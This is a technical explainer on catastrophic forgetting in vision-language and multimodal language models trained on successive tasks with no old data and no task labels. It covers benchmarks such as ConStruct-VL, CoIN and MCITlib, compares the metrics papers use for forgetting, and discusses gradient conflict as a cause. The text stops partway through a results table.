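# Catastrophic forgetting in vision-language models trained on successive tasks without old data or task labels

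## What does it mean to train on one task after another with no old data and no task labels?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training a neural network on something new. This makes it harder to improve a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text together, one skill at a time. Suppose the owners of such a model use it to check captions and find that it misses wrong colours. They train it on photographs with true and false colour captions until it reliably rejects "a pink dog" for a brown one. Later they find that it confuses "on the couch" with "under the couch", so they train it on spatial relations, with new photographs and none of the old ones. Users then send it captions that depend on colour, position or both ("a brown dog under a couch"), and nobody tells the model which of these to check. If the second round of training has damaged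 its judgement of colour, it will miss wrong colours again.

*ConStruct-VL* (Smith, Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the problem with the same pair of tasks, colour and then spatial relations, and introduced the first benchmark for it. The model has to learn structured concepts, which are the parts of a caption that do more than name objects, such as a colour, size, material, state, action or spatial relation. In every task, the model is given an image and a text and must answer yes or no, and only the kind of concept that decides the answer changes from task to task.

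Researchers found this kind of forgetting in neural networks decades before vision-language models existed. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks drastically forgot one set of data after even a little training on another. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less.

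### The parts of the model

Smith and colleagues started from BLIP, a model that Li, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced in *BLIP*. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A text encoder, built like the language model BERT, does the same for the words. Cross-attention layers then join the two streams. For each word, such a layer compares the word's vector with the vectors of all the patches and adds in a weighted mix of the patches, with the most relevant ones weighted highest, so that the vector for "pink" comes to carry information about the dog's fur. At the end sits a classifier head, a small network that turns the combined vector into a probability that caption and image match. With I for the image and T for the text, the whole model is

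$$M(T,I) = C\big(D(E_T(T),\,E_I(I))\big),$$

where the two E's are the encoders, D is the part with cross-attention and C is the classifier head. In the version that Smith and colleagues used, it has 224 million trainable weights.

All these parts are pretrained before the task sequence begins. Li and colleagues trained BLIP on 14 million images with their captions, and in larger runs on 129 million. One of its three training objectives was to decide whether an image and a text belong together, which is the same yes-or-no decision the caption tasks require. The model therefore starts with a mediocre ability to judge colours and positions, and training on the sequence can make it worse.

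A multimodal large language model has no classifier head and instead writes its answer as text. Yu, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, describe the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a projector that translates image features into vectors the language model can take as input, and a language decoder. The decoder receives the translated image and a written instruction, and produces its answer one word piece at a time. Only the wording of the instruction specifies the task. The model therefore has more to forget. *SEARS* (2026) includes the ability to carry out earlier instructions and meet their requirements for a response among the things to retain. A model may still recognise what is in the picture but fail an old task because it now writes a sentence where the instruction required one word.

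### Fine-tuning, adapters, distillation and replay

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on data for a task, adjusting its weights step by step to reduce its errors on that task. Sequential fine-tuning does this for one task after another, with no protection against forgetting. It is the baseline against which all remedies for forgetting are compared.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many methods use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + AB. For example, BLIP's text encoder has a width of 768, and a 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, which Smith and colleagues chose, A is 768 by 16 and B is 16 by 768, which makes 24,576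 trainable weights, about 4% of the original number. One of the two factors starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the trainer can permanently add AB into W, and the model then runs at its original size and speed.

A model with few trainable weights can still forget a lot. The adapted layer turns an input x into Wx + ABx, and the second term acts on colour captions as much as on the spatial captions it was trained on. Smith and colleagues found that adapters alone did not stop the forgetting.

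Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For a sequence of tasks, the teacher is usually the model as it stood before the current task. If the older model gave a caption a 0.9 probability of matching its image, the training loss rises as the new model's probability moves away from 0.9. The comparison requires inputs but not correct answers for them, and the inputs need not come from the old task. Learning without forgetting, a well-known method of this type, uses the current task's inputs. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, it tends to work well when the tasks have similar inputs, such as when they are all natural images, though the new inputs may not exercise the old skill.

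Replay is a more direct method, in which the trainer stores some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into the new training data. Pseudo-replay uses made-up examples instead. Early work in 1995 used random patterns, while Smith and colleagues use earlier versions of the model to help generate altered captions. Made-up examples usually come without true answers, so an older copy of the model has to supply them, which makes pseudo-replay hard to distinguish from distillation.

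### The setting, stated formally

Let tasks 1 to n arrive in order, with training sets D₁ to Dₙ, and let $L_s(\theta)$ be the expected loss on task s of a model with weights θ. After stage t the model should do well on everything it has met so far:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} L_s(\theta), \qquad \text{with only } D_t \text{ available to read.}$$

*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives essentially this objective for multimodal large language models. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, summed over its tokens.

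The trainer can estimate only one of the t terms in the sum, the one for the current task. Sequential fine-tuning minimises that term alone. Joint training minimises the whole sum, so researchers use it as an upper reference point, but the setting rules it out because it needs the old data. Companies do roughly the same as joint training. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report that practitioners tend to retrain from scratch on all their data at intervals, despite the cost. The setting matters to those who cannot do that because the old data is gone or was never theirs. They still have the old weights, and many of the remedies use those weights to build a stand-in for the missing t − 1 terms.

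Three restrictions go by similar names in this literature, and a method can face any one of them without the others. The trainer may have no stored examples from earlier tasks, the model may not be given a label at inference showing which task an input belongs to, and the trainer may not be told during training when one task ends and another begins. The setting here imposes the first two and almost never the third.

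### No stored examples

Old data may be unavailable for training because of who owns it. Smith and colleagues point out that a deployed model's errors are discovered one after another, and that the natural fix for each is to fine-tune on data from the place where it appeared. That data is often private. It may be held by different institutions or belong to different users of a social network, and the captions can be as sensitive as the pictures. Copyright can also restrict access. Whoever trains the model on spatial relations may have no right to see the photographs used earlier to train it on colours.

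Research on continual visual question answering, where a model learns successive kinds of questions about images, has often assumed that some old data can be kept. *Psycholinguistics meets Continual Learning* (Greco, Plank and colleagues, 2019) included a rehearsal method that fine-tunes on the whole second task plus a small random sample from the first. *Ask and Remember* (2025) objects that stored images can show people's identities and car number plates, and proposes keeping only the old questions. On two standard datasets, this did better than methods that store complete image-question pairs. It is a good compromise when only the images are sensitive, but it would not suit a private caption collection, where the text is sensitive too. It is also not data-free, since the old questions are part of the old examples. *One VLM to Keep it Learning* (2024) stores no old data and instead has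 the model generate question-answer pairs.

The definition of "data-free" is imprecise. Everyone allows a method to keep earlier weights. Smith and colleagues exclude an earlier method, REMIND, because it stores training data in compressed form. But Yu and colleagues keep a running average of products of image features from earlier tasks, in a single matrix whose size does not grow with the number of tasks. This average combines a great many images and is very different from a stored photograph, but it does come from the old data. Whether a hospital would allow the matrix to be shared outside depends on the hospital's terms.

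### No task identity at inference

The definitions in *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) show how much a task label helps. In task-incremental learning, the model has the label and must learn a function from an input and a task to an answer. Training a separate network for each task and using the label to pick one trivially prevents forgetting, so the open question is how to share knowledge between tasks and reduce the total size. In domain-incremental learning, the model has no label, the possible answers are the same in every task, and the function runs from the input alone to an answer. Separate networks then work only if the model can first identify the task. A sequence of yes-or-no caption tasks fits this second definition.

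*CLiMB* (Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from the same year as ConStruct-VL, poses an easier version of the problem. It trains a model on four quite different tasks in a row: answering questions about an image (with 3,129 possible answers), judging whether a caption is true of a pair of images, deciding whether an image supports a hypothesis, and answering four-way multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Each task has its own classification layer, so the model must be told which task it is doing before it can answer. Learning algorithms may also store old examples. Under these rules, using a separate set of adapters for each task prevented forgetting and added 3–4% more parameters per task. That result is sound, but it depends heavily on the task label. Srinivasan and colleagues list the model's awareness of the task among the benchmark's limitations, and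 suggest choosing adapters from the input as a next step.

Smith and colleagues doubt that a method can select the right adapter from a caption. Captions are free text with no explicit indication of the skill required, and one caption may require several. "A brown dog under a couch" involves both colour and spatial relations, so selecting only the colour adapter or only the spatial one would be wrong. They conclude that methods that have to detect the task are not reasonable in this setting, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adopt the same reasoning in *Stabilizing Zero-Shot Prediction*.

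The argument is good for captions but weaker for multimodal large language models, whose instructions often reveal the task. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StrLoRA*, plotted the text and image features of examples from several datasets. The image features overlapped heavily, while the text features formed a well-separated cluster for each task. A prompt can therefore reveal the task even when a benchmark withholds the label. By the definitions above, clearly distinguishable tasks count as task-incremental even without a label. If a method does well by inferring the task from an instruction, its success is weak evidence that it could sort captions that mix skills.

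### Task boundaries during training

A method can work without task labels at inference but still need to be told during training when the task changes, and most methods do. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey, places the vast majority of continual-learning algorithms in this group. These methods use the task boundaries to decide when to adjust the model. Smith and colleagues freeze the old adapters at each boundary and add a new layer of them. Yu and colleagues fix the directions in which the projector may change at the start of each task, then merge the change into the weights at the end. In *CoPre-MoE*, Hu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) train a group of small modules for each task and, when the task ends, merge those that duplicate the work of older ones.

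A paper's description of the problem does not always match its training procedure. Gao and colleagues describe ConStruct-VL as a problem without fixed task boundaries, but their training procedure goes through the tasks one at a time and treats the first differently from the rest.

Che and colleagues removed the task boundaries by training models on a stream of 25 chunks of 2,000 examples, each chunk a shuffled mixture from between one and eleven datasets. With the model InternVL3.5-8B, plain LoRA fine-tuning averaged 59.6% over the stream. SMoLoRA, an earlier method that distributes inputs among several adapters to reduce forgetting, did worse, averaging 51.4%. MoELoRA, another multi-adapter method, averaged 60.2%, and their own method, which selects adapters by the instruction text, reached 61.9%. Old tasks keep reappearing in such a stream, which itself counteracts forgetting, so these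 figures cannot be compared with those from a strict sequence of tasks. They do show that a method that works with known task boundaries may not work without them.

Even where task boundaries exist, someone chose where to put them. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate another network whose weights changed gradually. They divided the same stream of data into coarser or finer tasks while keeping the amount of computation fixed. With finer divisions, the network did worse on the parts of the stream least like the final task and better on those most like it, including some from much earlier. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern. These were toy networks, so the sizes of the effects can't be assumed to hold for BLIP. But the designers of every benchmark also have to choose where to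 divide tasks. Colour and material, for example, are separate tasks in ConStruct-VL but could as easily have been one.

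## How is forgetting measured, and how large is it?

Two groups have fine-tuned BLIP on the same seven caption tasks without any protection against forgetting. One reported average forgetting of 6.9 points and the other 30.3. The difference comes mostly from how they calculated forgetting, and much less from how the model behaved.

### Seven tasks made from true and altered captions

Smith and colleagues built the seven ConStruct-VL tasks from two public collections of annotated photographs, Visual Genome and Visual Attributes in the Wild. They followed VL-Checklist, an earlier test suite that sorts such annotations by kind of concept. Four tasks concern a single object's attributes: size, colour, material and what it is doing by itself. Two concern relations between objects, namely where one is relative to another and what one is doing to another. The remaining task concerns an object's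 state.

Each item is an image with two captions, a true one and a copy with a single concept altered, so that "a brown dog" might become "a pink dog". Recognising the dog doesn't help, because both captions mention it. Half the captions are false, so a model that has completely lost the skill will still score about 50% by guessing.

Visual Genome provides data for all seven tasks, and Visual Attributes in the Wild for only the five on attributes and state. With the two datasets combined, the tasks range from about 5,000 to 75,000 items. Smith and colleagues used 80% of each task's items for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, with no overlap. Their main sequence, in an arbitrary order, was spatial relations, size, material, actions between objects, colour, state and actions of a single object. They also ran the same seven tasks on Visual Genome alone, and four tasks on Visual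 Attributes in the Wild, leaving out material, which BLIP already handled best before training on any of the tasks.

For each task, they trained for up to 12 passes through the data and kept the version of the model that did best on that task's validation set. Without validation data from earlier tasks, this method can pass over a slightly earlier version that retained more of the old skills.

### From a matrix of accuracies to one number

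After each stage of training, researchers test the model on every task it has learned so far and write the results as a matrix. The entry $A_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task j after stage i. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After stage 2 | 80 | 88 | | 84 |
| After stage 3 | 70 | 82 | 91 | 81 |

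Final accuracy is the average of the bottom row, 81. It describes the model that people would actually use. The cumulative average is the mean of the right-hand column, (90 + 84 + 81)/3 = 85. It is usually higher than final accuracy, because it includes early stages at which the model had few tasks to remember. For n tasks,

$$\text{final} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{n,j}, \qquad \text{cumulative} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{i,j}\Big).$$

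Forgetting is harder to pin down. Gao and colleagues compare each task's final score with its best earlier score. In the example, task 1 fell from 90 to 70 and task 2 from 88 to 82. They leave out the last task, which the model has had no time to forget, so forgetting is (20 + 6)/2 = 13:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big(\max_{t<n} A_{t,j} - A_{n,j}\Big).$$

Smith and colleagues instead describe their measure as the average drop between consecutive models. Task 1 lost 10 points at stage 2 and another 10 at stage 3, and task 2 lost 6 at stage 3, so the average drop is (10 + 10 + 6)/3, or about 8.7. Their wording could also mean averaging the drops within each stage first and then across stages, which gives 9.

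Gao and colleagues divide the 26 lost points by the number of old tasks, n − 1. Smith and colleagues divide the same 26 points by the number of times an old task was retested, n(n − 1)/2. The divisors are close with three tasks (2 and 3), but with seven tasks they are 6 and 21, so the formula of Gao and colleagues gives a figure 3.5 times as large for the same run. The factor is exactly 3.5 only if each task's best score came right after the model trained on it.

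The same gap appears in a real run. *MCITlib* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a code library and benchmark for multimodal large language models, reports complete accuracy matrices. In one run, the open model LLaVA-1.5 learned six tasks in a row with a plain LoRA adapter. It forgot 18.9 points per task, measured from the best earlier score, while the average drop from one stage to the next in that run's matrix is 6.3 points.

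Papers on multimodal large language models mostly use backward transfer, which is the final score minus the score just after training on the task, so forgetting is negative. These papers still differ in the divisor they use to average it over tasks. *CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides by all n tasks, including the last, whose change is always zero. The figures from Guo and colleagues match division by n − 1. The invented example would score −8.7 with the first divisor and −13 with the second.

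Papers also compute final accuracy differently. Gao and colleagues average over tasks, so each task counts equally. Smith and colleagues evaluate the final model on the test data of all tasks together, which gives larger tasks more weight. If task 1 in the example had 7,500 test items and the other two had 500 each, the same ratio as between the largest and smallest ConStruct-VL tasks, pooled accuracy would be 71.9% instead of 81%. BLIP without further training, which cannot have forgotten anything, scores 77.8% on the pooled test data and 72.3% on the measure that averages over tasks and stages.

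A forgetting score also means little without an accuracy score, because a model can't forget a task it never learned. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, ModalPrompt lost only 0.15 points per task. But its accuracy just after training on each task averaged 52.7%, compared with 76.9% for plain sequential training.

### BLIP before and after seven tasks

Before fine-tuning, BLIP scored 77.8%, the highest of the thirteen pretrained models that Smith and colleagues tried. The better-known CLIP scored 63.0%. Fine-tuning all of BLIP's weights on the seven combined tasks, one after another, lowered its score to 73.9%, so training meant to correct seven kinds of error left it worse at checking captions. Average forgetting, by the stage-to-stage measure, was 6.9 points.

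Sequential fine-tuning does not always reduce accuracy below its starting point. On the seven Visual Genome tasks the fall was small, from 79.6% to 78.0%, and on the four tasks from Visual Attributes in the Wild accuracy rose from 74.7% to 80.2%. That second sequence is shorter, and its captions are cleaner because annotators had recorded explicit pairs of objects and attributes instead of writing free text. An average that includes earlier stages can also miss a decline in the final model. By that measure, fine-tuning improved BLIP from 72.3% to 80.8% on the seven combined tasks, even though the final model was worse than the original.

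Final accuracy also depended on which weights Smith and colleagues trained. When they froze the classifier head after the first task and kept training everything else, it was 77.4%, almost as high as BLIP's starting accuracy. When they froze the encoders and trained only the head, it was 64.9%.

Gao and colleagues later ran sequential fine-tuning on the same benchmark with the same data splits and reported a final accuracy of 65.2% and forgetting of 30.3 points. Joint training on the seven tasks gave 91.9%, so BLIP can learn all seven together, and training on them one at a time lowered its final accuracy by about 27 points. The gap was 31 points on the Visual Genome tasks alone (63.9% against 95.3%) and 26 points on five tasks from Visual Attributes in the Wild (67.1% against 92.6%).

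The 65.2% average understates the forgetting because it includes the task the model had just learned. If accuracy on that task was around 92%, the other six must have averaged about 61% at the end, down from about 91% at their best. Guessing gives 50%, so the model had lost nearly three quarters of its margin over guessing on those six tasks. Its accuracy on them was probably lower than before it was trained on any of the tasks.

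### Why the two sets of results differ

The two forgetting figures, 6.9 and 30.3, are on different scales. Dividing 30.3 by 3.5 puts it on the same scale as 6.9 and gives 8.7, so the two differ by less than two points.

Task order accounts for some of the remaining difference. The main runs by Gao and colleagues start with state and end with colour, but they also tried the order used by Smith and colleagues, starting from a version of BLIP with extra training on NLVR2, a dataset of statements about pairs of images. In that run, sequential fine-tuning ended at 71.7%, with forgetting of 22.2 points. This is about 6.4 on the stage-to-stage scale, close to the 6.9 of Smith and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since the starting model and training settings were different, but it is still good evidence that the two groups saw roughly the same amount of forgetting.

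The gap in final accuracy, 73.9% against 65.2%, has several possible causes:

- **Task order.** With the NLVR2-trained version of BLIP, switching to the order of Smith and colleagues raised final accuracy by 4.5 points, about half the gap.
- **Weighting of tasks.** Pooling the test data could move the figure either way, depending on whether the large tasks come early or late.
- **Learning rate.** This sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Smith and colleagues deliberately used a small one, 0.00001, for full fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues state 0.00125 for all their experiments, which is 125 times as large. If they did apply it to full fine-tuning, more forgetting would be no surprise.
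- **The classifier head.** Gao and colleagues describe freezing it after the first task. In the runs by Smith and colleagues, freezing it raised final accuracy, so this difference should have narrowed the gap.

The learning rate is the most likely explanation for any difference that order and weighting don't explain, though neither paper isolates its effect. A rerun of Smith and colleagues' protective method also suggests this. Both groups trained it at a learning rate of 0.00125, and its final accuracy was similar in the two papers (85.4% and 87.3%), but its reported forgetting rose from 0.75 to 6.1 points.

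Readers can safely compare methods within one paper if the methods share a task order and a starting model. Final accuracies from different papers are comparable only to within several points. Before comparing forgetting scores across papers, readers need to check the formulas, because a lower score may only reflect a larger divisor. Where a paper reports it, the accuracy gap between sequential and joint training is the most useful summary, because it shows how much of the achievable accuracy a model loses by learning the tasks in sequence.

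### How much task order matters

Smith and colleagues trained BLIP on colour, material and size in all six possible orders. Sequential fine-tuning ended at 84.6% on average (confidence interval ±1.3 points), and forgetting averaged 6.3 points (±1.2). Order therefore makes little difference with three closely related tasks.

It matters more with seven. Gao and colleagues compared three orders, again with the version of BLIP trained on NLVR2:

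| Order | Final accuracy | Cumulative average | Forgetting from best |
|---|---|---|---|
| State first, colour last | 67.2 | 73.6 | 28.0 |
| Spatial relations first, single-object actions last (as in ConStruct-VL) | 71.7 | 75.3 | 22.2 |
| Spatial relations first, colour last | 65.6 | 76.9 | 29.7 |

Final accuracy varies by six points across the three task orders, even though the tasks and the model are the same. If a new method is tested with a different order from an old one and beats it by less than six points, it may not be better. The order with the highest cumulative average also has the lowest final accuracy, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In both of the weaker orders, the last two tasks are actions between objects and then colour. Perhaps training on colour last is especially damaging, but three orders are too few to tell. Some caution is also needed because two sets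 of figures for other methods appear twice in the results, which suggests copying errors.

Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal with LLaVA on eight tasks. The final scores averaged 28.7% with a random order and 36.3% with an alphabetical order. The random order still had the higher cumulative average, 33.0% against 31.1%, so they judged the alphabetical order worse, although it produced a better final model. In the alphabetical order, the model learned object location and image classification early and soon forgot both, so their low scores lowered the average at almost every later stage.

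### Task sequences for multimodal large language models

Unlike ConStruct-VL, benchmarks for multimodal large language models use tasks that differ in subject, question type and answer format, and their scores have no fixed 50% floor.

Chen and colleagues' CoIN benchmark has eight tasks drawn from ten datasets. Six are forms of question answering, including science questions, questions from blind people and questions about text on book covers. The other two are naming the object in a picture and giving the coordinates of a described region. Training LLaVA on the tasks in sequence with a LoRA adapter lowered its average score from 61.4% just after each task to 28.7% at the end. Joint training reached 57.2%, which was not an upper limit here because the model did slightly better on most tasks when it had just trained on that task alone.

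The amount of training also affects the result. With a tenth of the data, backward transfer was −16.2 instead of −32.6, and the final scores averaged 30.9%, slightly better than with all the data. Another model, MiniGPT-v2, improved on its old tasks by 6.0 points on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the model had learned some tasks poorly the first time and got better at them as training went on.

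CoIN also scores answers in two ways. Strict scoring compares the output with the correct answer in the required form. In lenient scoring, a separate language model judges only whether the key information is right. When asked for the letter of the correct option after the last task, LLaVA wrote "New Hampshire" instead of "B", which earned zero under strict scoring and full marks under lenient scoring. LLaVA's backward transfer was −32.6 under strict scoring and −10.9 under lenient scoring. Much of the forgetting measured by strict scoring is therefore a failure to answer in the required form.

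MCITlib addresses another concern, that models may have been trained on some of CoIN's datasets before the sequence begins. Guo and colleagues chose two sequences on which LLaVA-1.5 does poorly before it is trained on them. One, UCIT, has six tasks, including captioning, diagram puzzles and arithmetic about pictured shapes. The other covers five fields: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. They score all methods on final accuracy, cumulative average, backward transfer and the average accuracy on each task just after it is learned.

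The five-field sequence comes from *MLLM-CL* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which also includes a sequence of four abilities: reading text in images, mathematics and logic, visual perception, and operating a screen interface. Training and test items come from the same datasets in the field sequence but from different datasets in the ability sequence. The ability sequence is a harder test and closer to real use because the model has to apply what it learned to unfamiliar material.

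The following averages, in per cent, are for LLaVA models with one LoRA adapter and no protection against forgetting. A dash marks a figure the paper does not report.

| Sequence | Before training | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN, eight tasks | 7.1 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| UCIT, six tasks (MCITlib) | 31.7 | 76.9 | 61.2 |
| Five fields (MCITlib) | 34.9 | 65.0 | 53.0 |
| Five fields (MLLM-CL) | 34.9 | – | 28.5 |
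| Four abilities (MLLM-CL) | 35.7 | – | 23.8 |

In three of the five rows, the model ended up better than it began, which led Guo and colleagues to conclude that sequential training damages these models less than it damages conventional image classifiers. In the other two rows, the model ended up worse than before any training, in one case after learning four abilities in turn and in the other, BLIP, after learning seven concepts.

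The most troubling discrepancy is between the two rows for the five fields. The tasks, their order and the base model are the same, and the untrained model's scores agree to the second decimal, yet one run ends at 53.0% and the other at 28.5%. On driving questions alone, the runs scored 25.4% and 0.8%. The difference must come mainly from the training. Guo and colleagues used an adapter of rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002, while Zhao and colleagues used rank 128 by default for their own method. Zhao and colleagues also observed that some models had adapted so closely to the last task that they gave answer options that did not exist. A change of settings can apparently almost double the unprotected baseline's score.

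The recorded matrices also show that lost accuracy can partly recover. In the run by Guo and colleagues, accuracy on satellite images fell from 78.3% to 68.9% after training on medicine and driving, recovered to 75.1% after science, and fell again to 69.7% after finance. A single forgetting figure compares accuracy at only two points in such a sequence.

Papers that name the same benchmark may test it differently. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) divides CoIN into ten stages, one for each dataset, while the original has eight. Matching results in different papers are also not always independent. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* lists 61.24% for sequential training on UCIT, with the same score as MCITlib on every task. For CoIN it lists 29.06%, and seven of the eight task scores match a variant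 run by Chen and colleagues in which each task had its own instruction wording. The eighth, for naming objects, is 28.51%, compared with 8.40% in Chen and colleagues' run. These baselines were almost certainly copied instead of rerun, which is a common way to save computing time, but several papers can then depend on the same training run.

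## Why do earlier skills erode?

Training BLIP on spatial captions changes the same weights that it uses to recognise colours, and the direction of the change determines whether colour recognition gets worse. Some of the apparent damage is only a change in how the model answers, which later training on a different task can partly undo.

### Conflicting gradients in shared weights

A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on a new task moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the new task's loss. With η for the step size and g for a gradient, the weights change by −η times g_new. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the inner product of its own gradient and the change in the weights: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The loss on the old task therefore changes by

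$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot(-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}) = -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

A training step on the new task lowers the old task's loss if the two tasks' gradients have a positive inner product, and raises it if the inner product is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses this sign to define transfer and interference between two examples, and notes that sharing more weights increases the potential for both.

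Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of (1, 0.5) for the old task and (−1, 0.5) for the new one. The inner product of the gradients is 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, so a gradient step on the new task with a step size of 0.1 raises the old loss by about 0.075 and lowers the new loss by about 0.125. Lowering the second weight helps both tasks, but the old task needs a lower first weight and the new task needs a higher one.

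Joint training would follow the average of the two gradients, (0, 0.5). The first components cancel, so only the second weight moves, and both losses fall by 0.025. The new task improves more slowly than it would if trained alone, but the old task improves too. Without old data, the trainer can't calculate the old gradient or measure the old loss. The trainer sees the new loss fall by 0.125 but doesn't see the old loss rise by 0.075, and such rises go unnoticed at thousands of later steps too.

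A trainer who knew the old gradient could avoid the rise in the old loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the standard proof that removing the new gradient's component along the old one makes the inner product zero, and the remaining change in the old loss then shrinks with the square of the step size. In the example, the corrected direction is (−0.4, 0.8). It lowers the new loss by 0.08 instead of 0.125 and leaves the old loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

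*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies a related restriction inside each layer. If a layer multiplies an old input x by its weights, a later weight change ΔW adds ΔW·x to the output. The method confines ΔW to directions that keep this addition close to zero. On an image classification dataset split into successive tasks, a stricter limit made the additions smaller, reduced forgetting and raised accuracy. This evidence comes from deliberately changing the amount of interference, but in image classifiers rather than vision-language models.

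The calculation holds for one small step, but a training run has many. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much the loss on old training data can rise over a whole run. The limit falls as the accumulated inner products become more positive, and it includes a term that grows with the square of the learning rate. This fits the suspicion that a larger learning rate partly explains why the two BLIP studies disagree, though an upper limit doesn't show how much forgetting occurs.

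Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of this kind of approximation in text-only language models. Its predictions for small weight changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions about forgetting over a full run failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest they had checked the approximation for. The inner product explains why a training step can hurt an old skill, but it predicts poorly which skills a model will lose.

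### One output for all tasks

A task label would let a model keep the answers to different tasks separate. Without one, BLIP uses the same yes-or-no classifier for every kind of caption. In the spatial task, the true caption and the altered one mention the same colours, so colour never decides the answer. Training on this task therefore does nothing to keep the model checking colours. Any change that makes it rely more on words like "under" lowers the loss, even if it also makes the model less sensitive to "pink".

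*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case of conflict between tasks in a very simple system. The second task ranged from a copy of the first to its exact opposite, in which the same inputs had opposite targets. Identical tasks caused no forgetting, while opposite tasks produced opposing gradients and the most forgetting. No network can give two different answers to the same input unless it has other information about which answer to give. For tasks in between, the measured overlap of the gradients varied a lot, and the paper treats it as a local sign of conflict, not a complete theory.

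Real tasks conflict less directly, but how much a model forgets still depends on what changes between them. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Continual Learning in Visual Question Answering with Modality-Aware Feature Distillation*, compared three ways of dividing questions about images into five tasks. In two of them, the depicted objects changed from task to task. In the third, the type of question changed, from counting to colours, scenes, subcategories and actions. They measured forgetting with a version of backward transfer that penalises a wrong answer less if its meaning is close to the right one. With sequential fine-tuning, the model ViLT lost 2.8 and 4.1 points when the objects changed and 32.9 when the question type changed. Another model, UNITER, lost 1.9, 3.9 and 22.4 points. Both models forgot little when the pictures changed but the questions stayed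 similar. New question types require new answers as well as new visual skills, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the larger losses.

In a model that writes text, tasks also compete for probability. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every word piece in its vocabulary, and these add up to 1, so making numerals more likely leaves less probability for everything else. This is harmless after a counting question, but a problem if numerals also become more likely when the user asks for a caption.

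### A bias towards the latest kind of answer

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*. They trained models on five skills in turn, without keeping old examples: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and reading clocks. After each stage, they tested the models on eight benchmarks that the training did not target, covering charts, documents, diagrams, science questions and other general abilities. Their main experiments used LLaVA-OneVision, and they repeated them with LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL. All three models have 7 or 8 billion weights.

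Training LLaVA-OneVision's whole language model on a bird task barely changed its average held-out score (76.4% to 76.3%), but training it next on counting lowered the score to 66.4%. The score then rose to 74.3% after training on medical images, even though these included no charts, documents or science diagrams. The model is unlikely to have relearned how to interpret such material from medical questions. More probably, it still had those abilities after the counting task but could not use them properly. The recovery was incomplete, and training on clock reading lowered the score again, to 66.9%.

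To measure the change in the model's answers, Zhu and colleagues built a counting-bias probe. They asked the model to caption 100 images, a task that rarely requires numbers. At each position in the caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 numeric word pieces, such as "3" or "seven", and then averaged these values over all positions and images. During training on counting, the bias rose sharply if they trained the whole language model but stayed near its original level if they trained only the attention layers. Across training stages and methods, held-out scores tended to be lower when the bias was higher (rank correlation −0.84).

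The captions show the same thing. The original model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After training on counting, one version wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange," so it could still recognise boots and their colours. After the medical task, the bias towards counting fell and normal captions returned.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the bias caused the forgetting. A larger overall change in the model could have caused both, since forgetting also tends to grow with distance from the starting model. The recovery is better evidence, because the bias and the loss both rose and then fell.

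The most striking case is in the detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL. These are its accuracies, in per cent, when Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model:

| Test | Start | After birds | After counting | After medical | After text | After clocks |
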